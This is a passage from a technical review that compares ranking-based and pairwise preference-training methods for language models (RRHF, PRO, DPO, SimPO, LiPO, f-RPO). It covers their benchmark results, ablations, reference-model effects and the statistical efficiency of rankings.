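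Xu and colleagues also tested DPO and PPO with small networks on an artificial task with eight prompts and eight responses, where the training pairs covered only some of the responses. DPO raised the probability of one response that appeared in no pair from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO's reward model made similar errors on uncovered responses, but the KL penalty kept the policy from acting on them. The experiment did not include RRHF or PRO.

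### What a reference model does and does not prevent

DPO's loss uses the reference model only in the difference between two log-ratios, so the loss does not change if both responses become less likely by the same factor. DPO therefore allows the same general decline in likelihood as a plain ranking loss. PPO differs because it penalizes departures from the reference model in the reward of every response the model writes.

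In Xu and colleagues' experiments, DPO failed most severely at competitive programming. They used DPO to train a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama on pairs of correct and incorrect programs from the CodeContest dataset. After one epoch, the model solved 0% of the test problems, compared with 15.2% for the SFT model, and wrote many meaningless fragments of code. Iterative DPO, which trains on the model's own programs, solved 3.2%. Entanglement is a plausible cause, since correct and incorrect programs for the same problem can share most of their tokens, but Xu and colleagues did not measure gradients.

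DPO also needs a reference model that fits the preference data. On SafeRLHF, DPO gave safe answers 55.4% of the time when its reference model had been fine-tuned only on Alpaca's instruction data. First fine-tuning that reference model on SafeRLHF's safe responses raised the share to 71.8% and made the answers more helpful. Some of DPO's stability thus comes from SFT done beforehand, much as RRHF and PRO get theirs from an SFT term during training.

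The KL penalty becomes essential when the model trains on its own new responses. RRHF with online sampling reached a reward of 0.34, but it gave the empty, friendly replies described earlier, and its perplexity was 63.78. Alpaca's perplexity was 14.34 before training, and offline RRHF runs from Alpaca stayed between 13.66 and 18.88. High perplexity alone would not have proved a collapse, because one offline run that started from LLaMA reached 67.12, and the rejected responses in HH-RLHF average 121.29. Yuan and colleagues identified the problem by reading the answers.

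The SFT term did not prevent this and may have made it worse. It trains the model to imitate whichever candidate has the highest reward. The dataset's own responses were still in the lists, but once the model found an empty reply that the reward model scored above them, the SFT term trained it to imitate that reply instead. The term works well as a safeguard when good responses from a fixed source rank highest, but poorly when the model can supply the top candidate itself.

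Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, which requires the reference model that RRHF had dropped, lowered the reward to −0.86 and the perplexity to 19.76. RRHF uses rewards only to order the candidates, so the penalty acts by changing that order. If a reply's log-probability is 120 higher than under the reference model, the penalty takes 1.2 points off its reward, which is as large as the difference in average reward between the two online runs.

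### Reference-free training since 2025

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, give a reason why dropping the reference model might work offline and fail online. They studied SimPO, whose loss includes PRO's plain ranking loss for pairs as a special case. DPO's derivation starts from a reward with a KL penalty. Replacing that penalty with a bonus for entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability, and following the same steps gives a loss on plain log-probabilities with no reference model. Dividing the log-probabilities by length and adding a margin then gives SimPO. These two additions do not follow from the derivation, and Çağatan and Akgün describe them as practical fixes.

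PRO's ranking loss for pairs thus has a possible underlying objective, apart from the division by length. To test whether that objective is safe online, Çağatan and Akgün used RLOO to train Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. One version used PPO's KL penalty, and the other replaced it with the entropy bonus, which adds $-\beta$ times a response's per-token score to the response's reward.

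At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, which works well with the KL penalty, all three models trained with the entropy bonus soon over-optimized the reward model. Lower rates helped the smallest and largest models, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model failed at every entropy coefficient, even at a rate of $5 \times 10^{-8}$, and never beat the SFT model. When training did remain stable, the bonus was not the cause, because the smallest model did about as well without it.

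The KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference model, which pulls the policy back. The entropy bonus grows as the policy's own responses become less likely, but it rewards further spreading and never pulls the policy back. A reply with a per-token score of −3 earns three times the bonus of a reply at −1, whether or not it makes sense. Limiting each update more tightly did not help the 2.8-billion-parameter model, even with a limit as small as 0.0001. Reversing the sign of the bonus, so that training favoured low entropy, stabilized the smallest model but not the 2.8-billion-parameter one.

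SimPO remains stable offline without a reference model, and Çağatan and Akgün suggest that the fixed dataset and the margin partly make up for its absence. They recorded how strongly the reference model favoured one response over the other in each batch of a DPO run, and the values stayed in a narrow range. A reference model may therefore supply little more than a bounded margin in offline training. They add that a reference model is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent over-optimization, which also depends on the learning rate, the margin and the size of the model.

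RRHF showed the same split between offline and online training in 2023, but Çağatan and Akgün tested neither RRHF nor PRO. They tried HH-RLHF, the dataset on which both methods became known, but dropped it because their DPO runs varied widely and did not beat SFT. Their results also come from single runs on one summarization task. PRO has no margin, so in offline training it would have to rely on its SFT term and the fixed candidates to stay stable. The online RRHF experiment suggests that the SFT term cannot replace a reference model once the candidates are no longer fixed.

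## Quality compared with pairwise DPO, and what longer rankings add

DPO can train on the preference pairs already in a dataset such as HH-RLHF, with less compute than RRHF or PRO needs on longer lists. A ranking method is worth the extra work only if it produces better answers than DPO, either when trained on the same pairs or because the model learns more from longer lists.

### DPO, RRHF and PRO on the same lists

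Song and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B with all three methods, on pairs from HH-RLHF and on lists of three responses, including one from Alpaca or ChatGPT. The table gives the evaluation reward on a scale from 0 to 100. Imitation means SFT on only the top-ranked candidate, which they call best-of-n for the longer lists.

| Training lists | Imitation of the top candidate | DPO | RRHF | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
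| Two HH-RLHF responses | 48.83 | 52.75 | 52.25 | 55.35 |
| Two HH-RLHF responses + Alpaca | 57.66 | 59.27 | 55.39 | 58.72 |
| Two HH-RLHF responses + ChatGPT | 63.83 | 64.10 | 63.12 | 67.97 |

DPO beats PRO by 0.55 points on the lists with Alpaca's responses, although Song and colleagues write in the caption to these results that PRO consistently gets more reward than every fine-tuned baseline.

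RRHF trails DPO in all three rows. It also trails plain imitation on both longer lists, by 2.3 and 0.7 points, so its ranking loss seems to have made the model worse. Yuan and colleagues found the opposite in their ablation, where the ranking loss produced most of the gain. They started from Alpaca, while Song and colleagues started from raw LLaMA, which may explain the difference. Song and colleagues give no settings for their RRHF run.

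PRO's lead over DPO depends heavily on the type of prompt. The next table shows the lead for each of the four parts of the HH-RLHF test set. A minus sign means that DPO scored higher.

| Training lists | Harmlessness | Helpfulness, base | Helpfulness, rejection sampling | Helpfulness, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two HH-RLHF responses | +8.5 | −1.6 | +0.2 | +4.9 |
| Two HH-RLHF responses + Alpaca | −1.3 | −1.5 | −0.3 | +2.4 |
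| Two HH-RLHF responses + ChatGPT | +5.3 | +2.9 | +3.1 | +4.8 |

On pairs, about nine-tenths of PRO's overall lead comes from the harmlessness prompts. Song and colleagues think harmlessness is easier to learn because it is mostly a matter of tone and politeness, while helpfulness takes knowledge that a small model lacks. A model can also score well on these prompts by refusing, so the lead on pairs is weak evidence that PRO makes a better assistant. The evidence for PRO is strongest on the lists with ChatGPT's responses, where PRO leads on all four parts.

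Song and colleagues also report only one figure per method, with no spread between runs. They do not say which value of $\beta$ they gave DPO, or whether DPO saw one pair or all three pairs from each longer list. Xu and colleagues, who did tune DPO, found that it performed much better than both RRHF and PRO on the same dataset.

No human evaluation shows whether PRO beats DPO, because Song and colleagues asked people to compare PRO only with the dataset's chosen responses. That comparison, the tie described earlier, probably used only 20 prompts from each of the test set's four parts, since every human percentage for those parts is a multiple of 5. On the online part, people preferred the dataset's responses by 30% to 20%, and GPT-4 did by 60% to 27.5%. Those responses came from Anthropic's later RLHF models, so they were probably harder to beat. On the base helpfulness part, GPT-4 preferred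 PRO by 77.5% to 22.5%, while people preferred each side 20% of the time and called the rest ties. With so few prompts and so little agreement between judges, the evidence for PRO's advantage over DPO comes almost entirely from one reward model's scores.

### RRHF against DPO and SimPO on newer models

In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) ran a larger benchmark on stronger models, comparing their own method with eight others, including RRHF but not PRO. They tuned the settings of each method and used two kinds of starting model. For the "base" models, they fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on chat data, then trained them on existing pairs from UltraFeedback. For the "instruct" models, they took the developers' released assistants, sampled five new responses to each prompt, scored them, and kept the best and the worst.

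The table gives length-adjusted win rates on the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo judges each answer against one of its own.

| Starting model | Before training | RRHF | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 8.4% | 11.6% | 15.1% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 6.2% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 22.0% |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 17.1% | 25.3% | 26.8% | 32.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 26.0% | 31.3% | 40.3% | 44.7% |

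RRHF improved every model, but it achieved about half of DPO's gain on the base models and a little over a third on the Llama assistant. It came close to DPO only on the Mistral assistant. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder technical questions, RRHF scored 18.1% to DPO's 16.3% on the Mistral assistant and lost to DPO on the other three models.

Meng and colleagues gave RRHF only one pair of responses per prompt, although for the instruct models they had five scored responses, which RRHF could have used as ten pairs. Their benchmark is therefore a fair test of RRHF's loss on pairs, but not of RRHF with six candidates, as Yuan and colleagues used it.

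SimPO shows which part of RRHF is at fault. Both methods use the per-token score and neither has a reference model, so these choices cannot explain why RRHF does worse than DPO. SimPO puts the per-token scores $p_w$ and $p_l$ of the preferred and the rejected response into a Bradley-Terry loss with a margin $\gamma$:

$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = \log\!\left(1 + e^{-(\beta p_w - \beta p_l - \gamma)}\right)$$

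Meng and colleagues removed the margin and the length normalization in turn on the two Mistral models.

| Version | Mistral 7B, base | Mistral 7B, instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO, no margin | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| SimPO, total log-probability in place of the per-token score | 11.9% | 19.1% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| RRHF | 11.6% | 25.3% |

SimPO beat both RRHF and DPO even without its margin. That version is PRO's ranking loss for pairs, with the scores multiplied by a constant, usually between 2 and 2.5, and no SFT term. Unlike RRHF, it still pushes the scores of a pair apart when they are already in the right order. The result suggests PRO's smooth loss suits dialogue better than RRHF's cut-off, but Meng and colleagues did not test the cut-off, the scale and the SFT term separately, so any of the three could be responsible.

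Yuan and colleagues dropped the margin to avoid tuning it, but including it seems to help, by 4.7 points on one model and 1.2 on the other. The margin does need tuning, because the win rate rose and then fell as $\gamma$ increased, even though the model kept getting better at ranking pairs it had not trained on.

Dividing by length made the biggest difference, which supports RRHF and PRO's choice to do so. Without this division, SimPO produced long, repetitive answers. DPO's comparison with the reference model also partly corrects for length, since a long response has a low probability under both models.

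Meng and colleagues also found that, among the training pairs DPO's own score ranked correctly, almost half had a higher per-token score for the rejected response. They regard this as a weakness because they think the per-token score is close to what guides a model when it writes. RRHF trains the model to give better responses higher per-token scores, yet it scored below DPO on AlpacaEval 2, so putting these scores in the right order is not enough to produce better answers.

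SimPO did not collapse in training, even with no SFT term and no reference model, whereas PRO's loss collapsed without its two safeguards. Meng and colleagues credit a small learning rate, a varied dataset and the robustness of pretrained models. The starting point probably matters as well, because SimPO started from models that could already follow instructions, while PRO trained raw LLaMA to do so in the same run.

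### Do longer lists help?

Adding a third response raised every method's score in Song and colleagues' experiments, so they went on to test PRO on lists of up to five. They extended the original pairs in four ways:

- one, two or three responses from Alpaca
- one, two or three responses from ChatGPT
- one response each from Curie (a version of GPT-3), Alpaca and ChatGPT, added in that order, from worst to best
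- responses from different models in random order

Longer lists generally gave better results. Extra responses from Alpaca helped little after the first, while each extra response from ChatGPT improved results further. Three responses from three different models did almost as well as three from ChatGPT.

These gains do not show that the ranking itself helps, because a longer list also tends to have a better response at the top. Adding ChatGPT's response raised PRO's score by 12.6 points, but it raised the score of plain imitation, which uses only the top response, by 15.0. Adding Alpaca's response raised PRO's score by 3.4 points and imitation's by 8.8. PRO led imitation by 6.5 points on pairs, but by only 4.1 with ChatGPT's response added and 1.1 with Alpaca's. PRO also relies more on imitation as lists get longer, because the weight of its SFT term grows with their length.

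One result from Song and colleagues is harder to explain by a better top candidate. Lists with one response from Curie and one from Alpaca trained a better model than lists with two from Alpaca. Curie's responses score 48.71 on the evaluation reward and Alpaca's 52.72, so a Curie response should take the top place less often than a second Alpaca response. Song and colleagues think varied responses, including bad ones, teach the model what to avoid. Two samples from Alpaca may also be near-copies, which the Plackett-Luce model handles badly.

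A cleaner experiment would keep the same top candidate in every list and vary only the number of responses below it. Song and colleagues did not run this experiment, but one of their ablations is similar. They removed every contrast from PRO except the first, so the model was not trained to rank the candidates below the best one against each other.

| Training lists | Full PRO | First contrast only |
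|---|---|---|
| Two HH-RLHF responses + Alpaca | 58.72 | 58.11 |
| Two HH-RLHF responses + ChatGPT | 67.97 | 67.75 |

Learning the rest of the ranking added 0.61 and 0.22 points, too little to distinguish from noise without repeated runs. The shortened version scored slightly higher on the harmlessness prompts in the first row and the online prompts in the second. A ranking of three responses has only one contrast after the first, so the recursion could matter more with five responses, but Song and colleagues report no such ablation at that length.

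### What a ranking loses when split into pairs

Song and colleagues' claim that pairwise comparisons explain RRHF's weaker results is doubtful. RRHF compares every pair in the list, including the best response with the worst, and together these comparisons determine the ranking. DPO also compares responses in pairs, yet it beat PRO on the lists with Alpaca's responses. If pairwise comparisons were the problem, RRHF should also fall further behind PRO as lists grow. It trailed by 3.1 points on pairs and 3.3 on the lists with Alpaca's responses, but by 4.9 on the lists with ChatGPT's.

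The two kinds of loss also push a model in much the same direction. Suppose five ranked candidates have equal scores, as they always do when DPO training begins. These are the gradients on their scores, where a negative value means training raises the score.

| Loss | Best | Second | Third | Fourth | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry on all ten pairs | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| Plackett-Luce on the whole ranking | −0.80 | −0.55 | −0.22 | +0.28 | +1.28 |

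Both losses raise the better responses and lower the worse ones, but Plackett-Luce puts 82% of its downward push on the worst candidate, compared with 67% for the pairwise loss. The losses differ in emphasis, and neither captures a global feature of the list that the other misses.

Splitting rankings into pairs reduces statistical efficiency. Statisticians call this rank breaking (*Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, 2016). In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) analyse the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. They assume that people rank responses according to a Plackett-Luce model and that the true reward is a linear function of known features. Under these assumptions, fitting the pairs and fitting the whole rankings both converge to the true reward as the data grow, but fitting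 the whole rankings gives a less variable estimate because the pairs from one ranking overlap. If a person ranks A above B and B above C, it follows that A is above C, but the pairwise method counts that third pair as a separate judgement.

This loss can be calculated by hand in the simplest case, where people have no real preference among the responses. The next table measures each method against independent comparisons of two randomly chosen responses from the list. For $n$ responses, a whole ranking is worth $2(n - H_n)$ such comparisons, where $H_n = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n$. Fitting all its pairs is worth $3n(n-1)/(2(n+1))$, and using only the choice of the best response over the rest is worth $2(n-1)/n$.

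| Length of ranking | Pairs it contains | Worth of the whole ranking | Worth when split into all pairs | Worth of the first contrast only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.33 | 2.25 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 10 | 5.43 | 5.00 | 1.60 |
| 8 | 28 | 10.56 | 9.33 | 1.75 |

Splitting a ranking into pairs loses less than 4% of the information at length three, 8% at length five and 12% at length eight, so pairs keep most of the value of a long ranking. In theory, PRO's shortened version should lose much more, because it keeps only 57% of the information at length three, but reward barely dropped in the ablation. One likely reason is that a reward model ranked those lists. It would give the same ranking every time, so extra comparisons had no disagreement between judges to average out.

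Keeping only some of the pairs from each ranking can bias the estimates, which is worse than making them less precise. Suppose people rank A, B and C according to Plackett-Luce scores of 2, 1 and 0, and a researcher keeps only the best and worst response from each ranking. A comes first and C last in 48.6% of rankings, and the reverse happens in 2.4%. Those odds of 20 to 1 imply a gap of 3 between A and C, when the true gap is 2. The estimated gap is 1.8 between A and B and 1.2 between B and C, when both are really 1. Using all the pairs would give correct estimates. SimPO's instruct models were trained on the best and worst of five responses, but a model ranked those responses, so this exact distortion would not arise.

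None of this theory covers RRHF's own loss, which is not a Bradley-Terry fit.

Zhu and colleagues also prove that a policy that picks the response with the highest fitted reward can stay well short of the best policy, however many comparisons it learns from. It may pick a response that the data hardly cover and whose reward is overestimated. A pessimistic method, which lowers its reward estimates for rarely seen responses, avoids this problem with both pairs and whole rankings. Longer lists may therefore help more by covering more kinds of response than by ranking them more finely, which would fit the gain from adding Curie's answers.

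### Ranked losses since 2024

Later researchers kept the longer lists but changed the loss. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, borrowed from learning to rank, the field that studies how search engines order documents. They treat the prompt as the query and the candidate responses as the documents. Their preferred loss, LiPO-λ, is a weighted sum over pairs of DPO scores:

$$L = \sum_{\psi_i > \psi_j} \Delta_{ij}\, \log\!\left(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\right), \qquad \Delta_{ij} = |G_i - G_j|\cdot\left|\frac{1}{D_i}-\frac{1}{D_j}\right|$$

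The label $\psi_i$ is the average probability, according to a reward model, that a response beats each of the others on the list. The gain is $G_i = 2^{\psi_i}-1$, and the discount $D_i$ is the logarithm of one plus the response's rank in the list as the model being trained currently orders it. If all the weights $\Delta_{ij}$ equal 1, the loss is DPO applied to every pair.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the need for weights with two lists, one with labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 and the other with labels of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. A loss that sees only the order treats them alike. If the model already has the right order, and the logarithm is to base 2, LiPO-λ assigns these weights:

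| Pair | Labels 0.99, 0.50, 0.01 | Labels 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| Best and second | 0.211 | 0.0036 |
| Best and third | 0.490 | 0.0098 |
| Second and third | 0.053 | 0.0013 |

The near-tied list has about one-fiftieth as much influence as the other list. Within each list, the pairs that include the top response have the most influence, which makes sense for a model that will give only one answer.

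Liu and colleagues tested the losses on Reddit summaries and on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model on eight of its own samples per prompt, ranked by an 11-billion-parameter reward model. Pairwise DPO, the ranking version of DPO, and LiPO-λ all did better with lists longer than two. LiPO-λ gained the most and kept improving as the lists grew. DPO also did better with all the pairs from each list than with one sampled pair at a time, so longer lists help even a purely pairwise loss.

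They class the Plackett-Luce objective, which they attribute to PRO, as ineffective. This finding only partly applies to PRO, because they tested the objective with DPO's scores relative to a reference model, whereas PRO uses per-token scores and an SFT term. They also write that PRO ignores the size of the labels, but this overlooks PRO's temperature, which depends on the reward gaps.

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared RRHF, PRO and both versions of DPO in *Self-supervised Attribute-aware Dynamic Preference Ranking Alignment*. They trained Llama 2 7B on programming questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where a question often has several answers with different numbers of votes. They measured the results with a reward model and with PrefHit, their own preference metric.

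| Method | PrefHit | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.243 | 0.174 |
| DPO on pairs | 0.250 | 0.173 |
| DPO, ranking version | 0.257 | 0.170 |
| PRO | 0.303 | 0.180 |
| RRHF | 0.330 | 0.226 |
| Their own method | 0.366 | 0.230 |

RRHF beat PRO and DPO on both measures, the reverse of its place in Song and colleagues' results and in the SimPO benchmark. Yang and colleagues conclude that listwise ranking beats pairwise comparison, but they count RRHF as listwise. Their introduction classes it as pairwise, which describes its loss better and makes a pairwise method the best of the existing ones. DPO's ranking version improved on pairwise DPO by only 0.007 on PrefHit and did slightly worse on reward. DPO nearly tied with SFT, which suggests that it learned little here, perhaps because of its settings.

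Later work has also used PRO's first contrast without the recursion. *STAIF* (Hong, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trains models to follow instructions with many constraints, such as a tone, a format and a length. For each instruction, it generates one response that meets every constraint. It then drops or reverses some of the subjective constraints, such as tone, and uses the answers to the altered instructions as bad examples. These bad examples are not ranked against each other, so the loss only compares the good response with all of them at once, using DPO's scores.

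Hong and colleagues report that several bad examples give the model a stronger signal. Their full method adds a second stage of training with GRPO on constraints that a program can check, so the overall results don't isolate the effect of the longer lists.

The most direct recent comparison of pairs and rankings, *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026), found a small advantage for rankings. The researchers had five models of varying ability answer prompts from UltraFeedback, ranked the answers with a reward model and dropped the lists with near-ties. They then trained small models with pairwise DPO and with its ranking version, for the same number of steps. Afterward they ordered the candidates by per-token score and computed the rank correlation with the target order, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation. On Qwen2.5-0.5B the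 correlation was 0.031 before training, 0.100 after pairwise DPO and 0.113 after the ranking version. On two other models the ranking version led by about 0.005. If the number of lists per step equalled the number of pairs, the ranking version also processed more text.

A change of loss made a bigger difference. Haldar and colleagues propose a family of losses called f-RPO, whose best variant on that model reached a correlation of 0.165. Collecting its terms by response gives

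$$L = \sum_i B_i\, e^{-s_i} + \sum_i A_i\, s_i$$

where $s_i$ is the DPO score. The weight $B_i$ depends on how many responses rank below response $i$, and $A_i$ depends on how many rank above it and by how many places. The first sum raises a response's score and the second lowers it. For a list of five the weights work out as follows, with the score at which the two pressures balance.

| Rank | Weight $B$, raising the score | Weight $A$, lowering the score | Balance |
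|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0 | None, the score keeps rising |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.29 | −1.1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.54 | None, the score keeps falling |

Each term of the loss contains the score of only one response and uses that response's place in the ranking as a label, so the loss never compares two responses with each other. If this loss does beat the Plackett-Luce loss, a model can benefit from a longer ranking without the one-against-many contrasts that Song and colleagues thought essential.

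Models that ranked responses better did not always write better answers. Haldar and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini compare each trained model's answers with those of the model it started from. DPO's ranking version won 68.9% of the comparisons with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model but only 48.6% with an 8-billion-parameter one, which is no improvement. The f-RPO variant that did best on most models won 94.8% and 55.3%, respectively. They did not include pairwise DPO in this test, and they ran neither RRHF nor PRO with its per-token scores.
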